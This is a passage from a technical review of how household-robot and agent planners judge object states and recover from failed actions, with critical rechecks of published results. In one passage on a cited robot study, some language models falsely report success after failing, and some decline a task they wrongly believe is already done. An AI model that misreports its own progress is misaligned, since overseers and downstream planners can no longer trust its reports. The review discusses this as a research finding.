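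An experiment on everyday video supports the use of reference pictures in step 3. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) contains 404 pairs of frames that differ mainly in the state of one object, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. GPT-4o chose the correct one of two descriptions for 64% of the images, compared with 50% for guessing. It answered all three kinds of question correctly for only 10.9% of the pairs. The models usually erred by giving the same answer for both images.

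Ukai and colleagues then required one answer of each kind per pair, giving the label to the image the model rated more likely to fit it. This raised the share of pairs that an open model judged correctly to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could often distinguish the two images but lacked a consistent threshold for "open". A usable and an unusable example provide a reference point, which may be why the two extra pictures help ADAPT's judge.

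Reference pictures don't help when ADAPT judges the wrong object. In one static task, the agent had to cook a potato in a microwave that was free. CAPEAM without ADAPT did it in 96 steps. In the run with ADAPT, the microwave was only half in view, and LLaVA answered that it was not visible. The agent turned away, mistook a dishwasher for the microwave, judged it occupied and began to wait. After a while it judged the dishwasher available, tried to open it and failed. Chen and colleagues call such cases rare but don't count them.

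Moving the camera is an obvious remedy. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) built a robot that checks each precondition by asking a model five differently worded yes-or-no questions about the camera image and taking the majority answer. If the answers disagree, or the model reports that the view is insufficient, the robot asks the model for a better direction, moves that way, and repeats the questions. In 100 trials of four household tasks with a real robot arm on wheels, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. Those systems also differ in other ways, so the gain can't be attributed to camera movement alone.

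This procedure might have prevented the failure in the potato task, because one of its prompts asks whether the target is clearly visible. Rewording alone would not have been enough, because a model that mistakes a dishwasher for a microwave may do so in all five wordings.

Oloo and colleagues also found, in simulation, that questions about observable facts, such as "Is the robot holding the cup?", worked better than questions about whether an action was possible. ADAPT's prompts about lights and stains also concern observable facts, but ADAPT checks only before the agent acts. In Oloo and colleagues' simulated tasks, checking both before and after each action gave 66.5% success, compared with 53.0% for checking only afterwards and about 41% for checking only beforehand. The researchers deliberately made half of all grasps and cuts fail, which favours checking afterwards, though grasps also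 slip in real kitchens.

Another approach is to use probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a planner that gets a probability for each fact, such as the fridge being open, from the vision-language model's output. It updates that probability with every new image and plans over the set of states that remain likely. ADAPT gives a judgement the same weight whether the object, such as a microwave, is half visible or in clear view.

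### What ADAPT gained

Chen and colleagues added ADAPT to FILM and CAPEAM and report success rates over all test tasks. The appendix separates the results for static and dynamic tasks.

| Agent | Unfamiliar, static | Unfamiliar, dynamic | Unfamiliar, all | Familiar, static | Familiar, dynamic | Familiar, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILM | 16.73% | 1.82% | 9.34% | 13.55% | 0.11% | 2.77% |
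| FILM with ADAPT | 21.51% | 10.75% | 16.18% | 10.74% | 3.11% | 4.62% |
| CAPEAM | 37.05% | 1.41% | 19.39% | 37.85% | 2.19% | 9.25% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.24% | 3.65% | 21.10% | 38.31% | 4.03% | 10.82% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT, GPT-4o as judge | 37.25% | 1.41% | 20.88% | 35.04% | 2.42% | 8.88% |

The "up to 73.2%" improvement in the paper's introduction is the relative increase in FILM's success rate in unfamiliar rooms, which rose from 9.34% to 16.18%, or 6.8 percentage points. CAPEAM's rose by 1.7 points. Both agents still failed about 80% or more of their tasks.

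FILM's gain on dynamic tasks, from 9 successes to 53 out of 493, is large enough to take seriously. CAPEAM's overall gain is 17 more successes in 995 instructions, or 1.7 points. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.8 points even if each instruction were an independent trial. The instructions aren't independent, since all 995 describe only 223 demonstrations in four rooms. Comparing the two agents task by task could be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

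Chen and colleagues write that ADAPT is active only under dynamic conditions, yet the scores on static tasks also changed, and the potato error occurred in a static task. In unfamiliar rooms, 24 of FILM's 68 extra successes came from tasks in which nothing was unusable, where ADAPT should at best make no difference. In familiar rooms, FILM's successes on static tasks fell from 29 to 23 out of 214, and those of CAPEAM with GPT-4o as the judge fell from 81 to 75. Needless waiting or washing could explain the losses but not the gains, so some of the changes in these tables may have nothing to do with judging whether objects are usable.

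Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) confirm in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their paper that every result comes from a single run without error bars. They describe the run as deterministic. Repeating a deterministic run would give the same score, but it wouldn't show how much the score depends on the particular rooms tested.

The GPT-4o results are also inconsistent. The static and dynamic scores in unfamiliar rooms correspond to 187 and 7 successes, or 19.5% of 995 instructions, but the main table gives 20.88%. If the split is right, CAPEAM performed almost the same with GPT-4o as the judge as it did without ADAPT. That would support the researchers' view that a small model trained on the right images can beat a larger general one, although the newest model they ran inside an agent was GPT-4o, from 2024.

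ADAPT also increased CAPEAM's time on dynamic tasks from 72.6 to 210.8 seconds. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to longer episodes, with more waiting and washing. But the average episode grew by only 13 steps, from 358 to 371, which adds less than three seconds at CAPEAM's usual speed. Loading the model adds another 32.8 seconds. That leaves about 100 seconds unexplained, which at the reported 0.2 seconds per call would require about 500 calls, more than one per step. Builders would do better to measure the delay than to rely on the claim that the model runs only when needed.

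### True simulator states instead of images

Chen and colleagues also tested a rule-based version that reads each object's true state from the simulator. They compared it with ADAPT and weakened versions of ADAPT, all built on CAPEAM, on dynamic tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

| Version | Success | Goal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM alone | 6.15% | 33.49% |
| ADAPT without reference pictures | 6.15% | 33.49% |
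| ADAPT with LLaVA not fine-tuned | 16.07% | 42.47% |
| Full ADAPT | 27.69% | 44.01% |
| CAPEAM with rules and true states | 46.15% | 52.99% |

These scores don't agree with the appendix, where CAPEAM with ADAPT succeeds on 3.65% of dynamic tasks in unfamiliar rooms, not 27.69%. This comparison probably covers only 65 of the 493 tasks, which could explain the difference. The scores of 6.15%, 27.69% and 46.15% match 4, 18 and 30 successes out of 65. The untuned model's 16.07% can't come from 65 tasks, but it matches 9 successes out of 56.

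The appendix's 3.65% success rate on 493 tasks also works out to 18 successes. If the 65 tasks are a subset of the 493 and the results come from the same run, all of ADAPT's successes fall within those 65. It would then have solved none of the other 428 tasks, while CAPEAM alone solved three. The paper doesn't identify the 65 tasks. They could be microwave tasks, where the judge is most accurate, but that is a guess. Until the researchers explain the difference, 3.65% is the safer estimate of how CAPEAM with ADAPT performs on dynamic tasks in new rooms.

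The row without reference pictures is also suspicious, because it matches CAPEAM alone to the second decimal on both scores. Without the pictures, the judge may have returned "available" every time, so that ADAPT never intervened. An error in preparing the table could also explain the match.

It is unclear what the 65 tasks are, but CAPEAM solved 30 of them with true states and 18 with ADAPT. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reading an object's state from images, not planning. The comparison supports only part of this conclusion. Correct states let CAPEAM solve 12 more tasks, but 35 still failed, so something else in the agent was failing more often than the judge. The comparison also barely tested planning, because CAPEAM already had the right subgoals.

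Newer models, tested in a different setting, also do worse with images than with stated facts. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of recorded episodes in nine simulated environments. The models had to identify the task and the objective and decide whether the agent had succeeded. Given only rendered frames, GPT-5.4 got all three right in 32.0% of cases and Gemini in 34.7%. Given selected facts about the state instead, they reached 82.0% and 89.5%. Adding the frames to the facts lowered GPT-5.4's score to 76.5% and raised Gemini's to 92.9%.

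It is unclear how much of this applies to a microwave light, because some visual questions are now much easier for models than others. *RealityBench* (2026), which uses rendered scenes of solar installation and vehicle repair, reports that current models read text in an image almost without error but remain weak on measurements, small parts and spatial relations. A microwave's display might therefore be easier to judge than a stain on a mug. Where an appliance can report its own state, as some connected ovens and microwaves can, a builder should probably use that report instead of a camera.

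## What replanning from scratch does to a long plan

When ADAPT judges that a microwave is in use, it stores the action "open microwave", makes the agent wait, and then returns to the original plan. Chen and colleagues say conventional planners instead respond to failures by "replanning from scratch, which can disrupt long-horizon coherence". Coherence here means that the goal, the finished work and the order of the remaining steps stay consistent over a long task. The paper cites no source for this claim about replanning, and none of its experiments compares replanning from scratch with another response.

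Most of the best-known language-model planners rewrite only the next step or the rest of the plan, so "replanning from scratch" doesn't describe them well. They can still lose track of a long task, and whether they do seems to depend more on what information they have when they rewrite the plan than on how much of it they rewrite.

### Four responses to a refused action

If an agent tries to open the microwave and the action fails in the simulator, the "Global Planner" baseline in *SDA-PLANNER* (2025) regenerates the complete plan and executes it from the start. Other planners change less of the plan.

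| Response | What the planner writes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | nothing new | Inner Monologue, after a random slip |
| Choose another next step | one action | ReAct, Inner Monologue |
| Regenerate the remaining plan | every step not yet done | LLM-Planner |
| Regenerate everything | the whole plan | Global Planner |

ReAct has no separate plan to throw away. At each turn the language model writes a thought or an action, the simulator responds, and both are added to a single transcript. When the simulator refuses an action, the model reads one more line and picks another action. In ALFWorld that line is just "Nothing happens", so the ReAct prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) explains that it means the action failed.

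*ReAct* (2022) reports that the method's best run completed 71% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 45% for the best run without written thoughts and 37% for BUTLER. The thoughts probably help because they restate the goal and the remaining work. But some of the gain may come from the prompt's examples. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), ReAct's benefits appear when people write examples specific to the task.

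*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds feedback to the SayCan robot. After each skill, an image classifier reports whether the skill succeeded, and a person lists the objects in view. The language model can then repeat the skill or choose a different one. In some of the 120 test runs, people made skills fail by interfering with the robot. Over all runs, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks without feedback, 48.7% with success reports and 60.4% with both kinds of feedback. In the disturbed runs, SayCan without feedback completed none of the drawer tasks, because its language model received no report that a skill had failed.

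*LLM-Planner* rewrites the rest of the plan when an action fails or when the agent has spent too long on one subgoal. The new prompt contains the instruction, the subgoals finished so far and the names of the objects the agent has seen. If the agent needs a potato and has seen a fridge, the model can now plan to look in the fridge. Replanning helped the agent complete more parts of its tasks, but few additional whole tasks. In unfamiliar test rooms, with only the goal as an instruction, it raised goal-condition success from 18.47% to 22.89% and full success from 11.58% to 13.41%. With step-by-step instructions as well, full success rose only from 15.83% to 16.42%.

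### A new plan and a restart

"Replanning from scratch" can mean writing a whole new plan from the current state or restarting the original plan at step one. Let $P(s, G)$ be the plan that a planner writes for goal $G$ from state $s$. After $t$ steps, a sound replanner writes $P(s_t, G)$. An agent that restarts executes $P(s_0, G)$, which was written for the home's initial state, even though the home has since changed.

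In the milk task, suppose the agent reaches the table with the milk and can't put it down because the table is full. An agent that replans from its current state would put the milk on the counter, clear a plate from the table and fetch the milk again. An agent that restarts the old plan walks back to the fridge, fails to open a door that is already open, fails to take milk it is already holding, and returns to the same full table.

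A symbolic planner that receives the current state $s_t$ won't restart the task by mistake, because $s_t$ already includes the facts that the finished steps made true. A language model avoids this mistake only if its prompt describes the current state or the finished steps. If the prompt contains only the instruction, the model will probably plan from the usual starting state, and the agent will start the task over.

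LLM-Planner relies on its list of finished subgoals to avoid starting over when it replans. Its published pseudocode adds each newly seen object to the prompt but never adds a finished subgoal. The accompanying text describes the new plan as a continuation, so the omission is probably a mistake, but a planner that followed the pseudocode exactly would start over at every failure.

### What a new plan can lose

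When an agent replans from scratch, finished work is the easiest thing to lose. Suppose an agent has to put two mugs in a cabinet, and it drops the second after putting the first away. If the new plan begins with "find a mug, pick it up", the agent may take the first mug out of the cabinet, put it back and stop, leaving the second on the floor even though every action executed.

Huang, Xia and colleagues compared two versions of a planner in a simulated tabletop experiment. The first learned after each action whether it had succeeded. The second received a list of the subgoals achieved so far and also reasoned in writing before it acted. Over eight tasks with 50 episodes each, the first averaged a 43% success rate and the second 51%. The second did better on every task, including "stack all the blocks", where it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 10% for the first. A tower can fall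 after a successful placement, and a report on the latest action won't show that an earlier block is no longer in place. The written reasoning may account for part of the difference.

A record of progress can also mark unfinished work as done. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), four language models controlled a simulated robot that had to put three objects on a shelf and then swap two of them. Some models refused the swap because they concluded, before starting, that it was already done. GPT-4.1 completed the first task every time but only 44.4% of the swaps. Claude 4 Sonnet completed all of its swaps, though in only 16 attempts. The other three models often reported success after failing, so a replanner that relied on their reports would skip unfinished work.

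A new plan can also conflict with changes the agent has already made. If the agent moved the plate to the counter while clearing the table, a plan based on the earlier layout will send it back to the table for the plate. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, saw a related lapse in a real robot run by OpenAI's o3 model. The robot had to gather every object onto one table, and at one point it put a box there without looking at the table again. This worked only because the table still had plenty of room.

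Replanning often loses the cause of the failure too. LLM-Planner's prompt doesn't include which action failed or why. Its language model, GPT-3, ran at temperature 0, so it chose the most probable text each time. If a microwave won't open and the agent has seen no new object and finished no new subgoal since it last planned, the prompt is unchanged, and the model should write the same plan again. This may be why the two successes in *LLM-Planner*'s case studies involve finding or identifying an object (a cup in a cabinet and a desk lamp). Lima and colleagues warn that without an explicit report of the cause, the model may invent a plausible but incorrect one.

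Some steps can't be replayed. LLM-Planner has seven interaction actions. Six of them form pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing, but the seventh, slicing, can't be undone. Once the agent has sliced the only apple, a plan that starts by picking up a whole apple can't run, so the new plan has to start from the slices.

### The microwave that became free

Chen and colleagues illustrate their argument with the task "Microwave an egg and place it on the countertop". The microwave is in use when the agent arrives. CAPEAM, working without ADAPT, tries to open the door, and the simulator rejects the action. CAPEAM then turns right, turns left until it faces the microwave again, and repeats the two turns. The microwave becomes free meanwhile, but CAPEAM has no memory of the rejected action and never tries the door again. The episode fails after 797 steps.

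With ADAPT, the agent waits until the microwave is free, carries out the stored action and finishes the task in 206 steps.

The main text attributes CAPEAM's failure to repeated attempts at actions that could not run. The appendix describes one failed attempt followed by aimless turning, which is a different fault, since an agent that kept trying the door would eventually have got in.

The episode clearly shows a forgotten intention, but we can learn little from it about replanning from scratch. CAPEAM doesn't plan with a language model, and it already had the correct subgoals, so it didn't need a new plan. ADAPT also made two changes at once, recognising that the microwave was busy and remembering the action. An agent that only had the memory and tried the door again every twenty steps would probably have finished too. Savings this large aren't typical either, since ADAPT slightly lengthened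 CAPEAM's average episode.

Language-model planners can sometimes resume a suspended task. Lima and colleagues also ran their system on a simulated farm robot that had to scan plants at three places, and they made its battery run low partway through. In repeated trials, the robot drove back to its shelter, recharged and resumed the route where it had stopped. The model had the whole history of the task in its context, which probably made this easy. In the tests by Wang and Li, by contrast, the agent saw only its 16 most recent actions, and GPT-5.4 kept repeating itself. Lima and colleagues describe their trials as a proof of concept and give no success rates, so the trials don't show how reliably a language model can resume a task.

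### How quickly restarts become expensive

A simple model gives a sense of what restarting costs. Suppose a plan has $n$ steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and any failure sends the agent back to step one. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of attempted actions needed to get through the first $k$ steps. The agent needs $E_{k-1}$ attempts to reach step $k$ and one attempt at step $k$ itself. With probability $1-p$ that attempt fails and the agent has to begin again:

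$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-p)\,E_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k = \frac{E_{k-1}+1}{p}.$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this gives

$$E_n = \frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1-p}.$$

If the agent repeats only the failed step, each step takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and the whole plan takes $n/p$.

| Steps in the plan | Retry the step, $p=0.95$ | Restart, $p=0.95$ | Retry the step, $p=0.99$ | Restart, $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
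| 10 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 21 | 36 | 20 | 22 |
| 50 | 53 | 240 | 51 | 65 |
| 100 | 105 | 3,358 | 101 | 173 |

Restarting a ten-step plan adds few actions, which may be why the problem doesn't show up in short benchmarks. For a 50-step plan with 95% reliability per action, restarting after each failure takes more than four times as many actions as retrying the failed action. The total number of actions grows in proportion to plan length with retrying, but exponentially with restarting. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% delays the steep increase until plans are longer, but doesn't eliminate it.

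The model makes restarting look easier than it is, because it assumes that the agent can begin again from the original state. In a home, the agent would first have to put the milk back and close the fridge, or else write a new plan that starts with the milk out and the fridge open. An experiment that resets a simulated room between attempts will therefore understate the work of restarting.

The model also makes retrying look more effective than it is, because it treats every failure as random. An action refused because of an unmet precondition leaves the state $s$ unchanged, so if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$ was false before the attempt, it stays false until something else changes the state. If the fridge has a child lock, pulling the handle again will not open it. If the microwave is busy, the action fails every time until the cycle ends and then works. In both cases, retrying immediately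 wastes attempts, and under ALFRED's rules eleven failed attempts end the episode.

A planner therefore needs to know why an action failed before it can choose between repeating the action and changing the plan. Huang, Xia and colleagues describe a robot that had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl but could not lift the purple block, which they had made too heavy. When told that the block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one and completed the task. If the model had known only that the pick had failed, the gripper could just as well have slipped, and the right response to a slip is to try again.

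### Replanning after every step

Frequent replanning can work well when the planner knows the current state. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on a dumpling-making task where the wrapper-alignment step failed 30% of the time. An agent with one fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials. An agent that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100, averaging 4.4 steps per trial compared with 3.7 for the fixed-plan agent.

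Both figures follow almost directly from the set-up. The fixed plan gets one try at a step that fails 30% of the time, so it should succeed about 70% of the time. The replanning agent can try again, and the step fails five times in a row only about once in 400 cases. The planner is a small set of rules, not a language model. It reads the state of the task and lists the remaining steps, so it can't lose track of finished work. In the notation above, it computes $P(s_t, G)$ with a correct $s_t$.

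Other experiments in the same paper suggest that most of the gain came from retrying. Across three tasks, an agent with a fixed plan and no retries averaged 62%. In a separate experiment with the same failure rates, a fixed-plan agent that could retry a failed step and run a recovery action, such as resetting the wrapper, averaged 94.3%. The full system, which also replanned, reached 100%.

Qin and colleagues also tested a baseline that retried a failed step up to three times and another that regenerated the whole plan up to three times. Both averaged 92.7%, and their scores matched on each of the three tasks. Regenerating probably produced the same plan, which made it a slower way of retrying. The researchers note that the failures in their experiments are independent of one another and that failures on a physical robot may not be. If the problem had been a locked fridge instead of a slippery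 wrapper, retrying would not have helped, and replanning would have helped only if the rules contained another way to reach the goal.

### New plans that look worse and work better

Evidence about how language models themselves replan comes from outside the home. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave language models 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. When a subgoal kept failing, the model received its old plan, the history and the failure. It then had to list only the remaining steps if it judged the old plan salvageable, or start over if it didn't. It could replan once per task.

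After replanning, GPT-5 nano's plans matched human-written plans less closely. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the model's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a notation based on PDDL. Yet the agent completed more of its subgoals and tasks. The researchers attribute this to the new plans drawing on what the agent had found while exploring the site.

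Part of the apparent decline in the PDDL plans may come from the scoring. The share of human steps missing from them rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. But the prompt told the model to leave out steps it had already completed, and the published method describes no adjustment for this when it compares a new plan with the full human plan. A planner that correctly left out finished steps would lose points. This doesn't explain the decline in the English plans, where the share of missing steps barely changed. Those plans split human steps into smaller pieces more often and contained more steps that matched nothing in the human plan.

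It is also hard to tell how much of the gain in completed tasks came from replanning, because the researchers didn't test a second attempt with the old plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning, so the benefit may depend on the model. Starting over is also easier on a shopping site, where an agent can usually return to the home page, than in a kitchen, where it can't undo slicing an apple.

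### Measuring how much of the old plan survives

The web results raise the question of how closely a new plan should resemble the old one. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared adapting a plan that no longer fits the world with writing a new one from scratch. They called the similarity between the old plan and its replacement "stability", borrowing the term from control theory. They used classical planners, more than a decade before language models wrote plans. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), adapting the old plan produced new plans faster and with fewer revisions.

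Planning researchers usually measure stability by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. For an old plan $\pi$ and a new plan $\pi'$, the distance is

$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|,$$

and a smaller distance means a more stable plan. Take the egg task at the moment when the microwave refuses to open. Nine actions remain: open the microwave, put the egg in, close it, turn it on, turn it off, open it again, take the egg, go to the countertop and put the egg down. If the planner inserts a wait and changes nothing else, the distance is 1.

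A planner that starts from scratch might use the stove: go to the stove, put the egg in a pan, turn the stove on, turn it off, take the egg, go to the countertop and put the egg down. This plan drops six of the old actions and adds four, so its distance from the old plan is 10. It also no longer meets part of the instruction, which asked for a microwaved egg. Stability matters for people too, because anyone who has checked the old plan or is working around the robot has to take in every change.

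The measure should compare the new plan with the part of the original plan that remains. If it uses the whole original plan, including the finished steps, an agent that restarts from step one gets a perfect score of zero. In the milk task, the agent with the full table had one action left, and the restarted plan has five. The distance from the remaining plan is 4, one for each repeated action.

Even then, a plan with a low distance from the original can be bad. The measure ignores order, so a plan with the right actions in an impossible sequence has a distance of zero. A planner that keeps trying to open the same locked door also scores zero, because its plan hasn't changed. Stability is most informative alongside the success rate, for comparing how much of the plan was changed by two planners that complete about as many tasks. Chen and colleagues report success, goal conditions and path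 length, but not how much of each original plan survived, which is what their claim about coherence is about.

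## Repairing only the part of the plan that failed

After an action fails, a planner can revise just the affected steps and keep the rest. In the egg task, the repair could be as small as inserting a wait before "open microwave", which is close to what ADAPT does. Most repair methods also have to identify the affected steps, and they often get this wrong.

### Asking for one corrective action

*CAPE*, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, is an early repair method that builds on Huang and colleagues' planner. A first version appeared in 2022 and the full system in 2024, using OpenAI models that are now very old. When a step's precondition isn't met, the system adds an error message to the prompt, such as "I am not holding cereal", and prompts the language model for a correct step. The model might output "grab cereal", and planning continues from there.

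One corrective action can require another. A one-armed robot tried to pick up an energy drink while holding a cap. The language model proposed putting the cap on the door, but the robot was not near the door, so the model then proposed walking there.

Raman and colleagues varied how much information about each failure they put in the prompt, which always contained the task and the plan so far. They tested 100 tasks in seven VirtualHome homes and used a four-legged robot with an arm to test six tasks in two rooms.

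| What the model learned | VirtualHome, executable | VirtualHome, judged correct | Robot, executable | Robot, judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Huang and colleagues' planner) | 72.5% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 16.7% |
| The action failed | 97.6% | 41.1% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| Which action failed, on which object | 97.9% | 42.2% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Which precondition was unmet | 98.3% | 42.6% | 100% | 31.7% |
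| The unmet precondition, plus three examples of corrections | 98.6% | 47.0% | 100% | 45.0% |

In VirtualHome, nearly all the gain in executability came from learning that something had failed. Naming the cause added less than one point to executability and 1.5 points to correctness. The correctness scores are consistent with 270 individual judgments, which would make the 1.5-point gain a difference of four judgments. On the robot, naming the cause mattered much more, though the sample is only 12 plans.

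The difference may come from how easily the model could guess the cause of the failure. If a plan says "put cereal on pantry" and no earlier step picks up the cereal, the mistake is visible in the text. But nothing in a plan shows that the robot started sitting down or has only one arm. The heavy block in Inner Monologue was a similar case.

A planner that tried its next-best actions after a failure did much worse than the re-prompting versions. It needed 7.67 correction attempts per VirtualHome plan, compared with about one for the re-prompting versions, and only 76.4% of its plans were executable. Even a bare error message therefore helped the model choose a better action than its own list of alternatives did.

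Raman and colleagues assume that skills never fail for physical reasons and that someone has defined every precondition. Their method also adds corrections only where the plan stopped. If the mistake was in an earlier step, the model can compensate for it but can't change that step.

### Searching back for the cause

*SDA-PLANNER*, from September 2025, describes a planner that can revise steps before the failed one. In its main example, the agent picks up a pan at step 3, opens the fridge along the way, and fails to pick up a tomato at step 7 because it is still holding the pan. The other steps in the table are illustrative.

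| Step | Action | In the agent's hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | find pan | nothing |
| 3 | pick up pan | pan |
| 4 | find fridge | pan |
| 5 | open fridge | pan |
| 6 | find tomato | pan |
| 7 | pick up tomato | pan (the action fails) |
| 8 | put down tomato | not attempted |

The planner diagnoses the failure with a dependency graph, which holds the same information as a list of preconditions and effects. Some nodes stand for actions and others for facts about the agent or an object, such as what the agent is holding. An arrow from an action to a fact shows the value the action gives it, and an arrow from a fact to an action shows the value the action requires. For example, "pick up" requires an empty hand and leaves it holding the object. A language model can write the graph by listing each action's effects and then its preconditions.

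The repair then goes as follows:

1. The planner checks the preconditions of "pick up tomato" against its record of executed actions and finds that the hand is not empty.
2. It looks back for the most recent step that broke this precondition. With $h[t]$ the content of the hand after step $t$ and $v$ the value that the failed action needs, that step is

$$t_{\text{source}} = \max\{\,t < t_{\text{error}} : h[t-1] = v \ \text{and}\ h[t] \neq v\,\}.$$

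Here $v$ is "nothing" and $t_{\text{source}}$ is 3, the step in which the agent picked up the pan. If no step broke the precondition, the planner goes back to step 1. The planner then extends the section to be rebuilt backwards over any preparation steps just before the cause. "Find pan" only moves the agent into position for step 3, so the section starts at step 2. The planner also extends the section forwards for as long as the steps concern the pan or the tomato, which takes it to step 8. Next, a language model suggests corrective actions. The planner combines them with the original actions from steps 2 to 8 in a search tree, keeping only orders in which every precondition holds, and the language model chooses among the results. One valid order would be to put the tomato in the pan and then pick up the pan. The agent then reverses what it has done since step 2, as far as it can, by closing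 the fridge and putting down the pan. Finally, it executes the new version of steps 2 to 8 and continues with the old plan from step 9.

The agent can't reverse some actions, such as slicing. If it had sliced a loaf at step 5, it would leave the bread sliced. When it reached "slice bread" in the rebuilt section, it would skip the action and continue as though it had just sliced the loaf. *SDA-PLANNER* calls this "fake execution".

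Reversing also takes extra actions. Once the agent has put down the pan, its hand is free and it's standing near a tomato in an open fridge. It could take the tomato, but this method has it close the fridge and open it again first. But reversing ensures that the new steps start from roughly the state the planner wrote them for.

For a simpler failure, such as a forgotten "find tomato" step, the planner inserts the missing step and changes nothing else. If every precondition appears to hold but the action still fails, the planner assumes that the home differs from its expectations and writes new steps from the current point. An occupied microwave would fall into this group unless the graph recorded whether the microwave is free.

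The planner's record of executed actions can also be wrong. If the tomato slips out of the gripper unnoticed, the record still shows the agent holding it. "Put down tomato" then fails even though its preconditions appear to be met, and the planner looks for a problem in the home instead of checking whether the agent still holds the tomato.

### Repair compared with replanning on ALFRED

The researchers compared this planner with two others on ALFRED, all using GPT-4o-mini and the same low-level controllers.

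| Response to a failure | Success, familiar rooms | Success, unfamiliar rooms | Average success | Average goal conditions | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replan from the current step | 31.32% | 40.00% | 35.66% | 46.06% | 3.63 |
| Replan from scratch | 35.92% | 42.70% | 39.31% | 46.97% | 2.24 |
| Repair | 38.22% | 44.32% | 41.27% | 50.92% | 3.06 |

After the baseline that replanned from scratch wrote a new plan, the researchers reset the room by hand, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. This may be why it did better than replanning from the current step, where the agent had to deal with the room as it was. In a real kitchen, replanning from the current step could easily do better.

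Repair still did slightly better. The scores are consistent with 348 tasks in familiar rooms and 185 in unfamiliar ones. If those are the totals, repair completed 215 of 533 tasks, replanning from scratch completed 204, and replanning from the current step completed 183. Chance could easily produce the 11-task gap between repair and replanning from scratch, and the researchers used only one random seed. Repair's 32-task lead over replanning from the current step is better evidence that looking back for the cause of a failure helps.

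Local repair may not explain even that gap, because only the repairing planner had the dependency graph. A planner that rewrote the whole plan and checked it against the same graph might have done as well. The researchers also tested a version that gave the language model the violated preconditions as text and let it rewrite the section without the search tree. It did worse than the full method, so at least some of the benefit came from enforcing the preconditions.

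### Rewriting the rest of one subgoal

*SAGE* combines its gate with a simpler kind of repair. Its planner splits a task into two to five subgoals, writes a block of steps for each, and remembers where each block starts and ends. When a step fails, the repair works like this:

1. A program replays the completed steps in the gate's symbolic state to work out where things stand.
2. It finds the subgoal that contains the failed step.
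3. A language model receives that subgoal, the state, the failed action and the reason for the failure, and writes new steps for the rest of the subgoal.
4. The gate checks the new steps and, if they break a rule, the model gets one chance to correct them.
5. The planner attaches the blocks for later subgoals unchanged.

In the earlier example, the agent has put one mug in the cabinet and dropped the second. Putting away the first mug is a finished subgoal, so the repair can't send the agent back for it. The model only has to write steps for picking the second mug up from the floor. A repair takes at most two model calls.

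To measure how many model calls recovery takes, the researchers made one action fail partway through each task. Every method recovered every time. *SAGE* needed 1.18 calls on average, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for three planners that rewrote the whole plan. On longer tasks, made by joining two or three shorter ones, those planners used 2.6 to 3.3 times as many calls as *SAGE*.

Every method recovered from 100% of the failures, which suggests that the failures were easy to repair. This experiment therefore compares how many calls the methods use, not how reliable they are. The three other planners also use several calls to write their initial plans. A planner that rewrote the whole plan in one call would need about one call per recovery, which is no worse than 1.18, although each call would produce more text.

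*SAGE* also uses about seven times as many tokens per task as a planner that writes its plan in one call. Its initial plan takes one call to list the subgoals, one for each subgoal, and up to one more for each block the gate rejects. With three subgoals, that is four to seven calls before the agent moves. Saving about two calls per failure therefore helps most when failures are frequent, or when the planner would have split the task into subgoals anyway.

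The published algorithm checks the new steps for the failed subgoal, but it attaches the later blocks without checking them against the state that the repair leaves behind. This matters more on long tasks. If the repaired subgoal puts the milk on the counter because the table is full, a later step that picks it up from the table will fail.

### Whether changing a plan is easier than writing one

Changing a few steps of a plan does not always take less work than writing a whole new one. In 1995, Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler compared the worst-case complexity of the two jobs for planners in the STRIPS tradition and found no guaranteed saving from reusing an old plan. Part of the reason is that a program able to repair any plan could also write one from scratch by "repairing" an empty plan, so repair can't always be easier.

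Nebel and Koehler showed that repairing a plan can be strictly harder than planning from scratch if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. The planner then has to find a plan that works and also determine which old steps it can keep together. For some kinds of problem, finding the plan closest to the old one is hard even though finding a working plan is easy.

These are worst cases, and they don't contradict the experiments in which Fox and colleagues found adapting a plan faster than replanning, but they do suggest that a builder shouldn't insist on the smallest possible change. *SAGE* avoids the hard part of the problem because the subgoal boundaries determine in advance which steps to keep. The result also has little direct bearing on language models, whose computation depends mainly on how much text they read and write. Repair saves them computation if they can find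 the right steps to change.

### A separate agent for each subgoal

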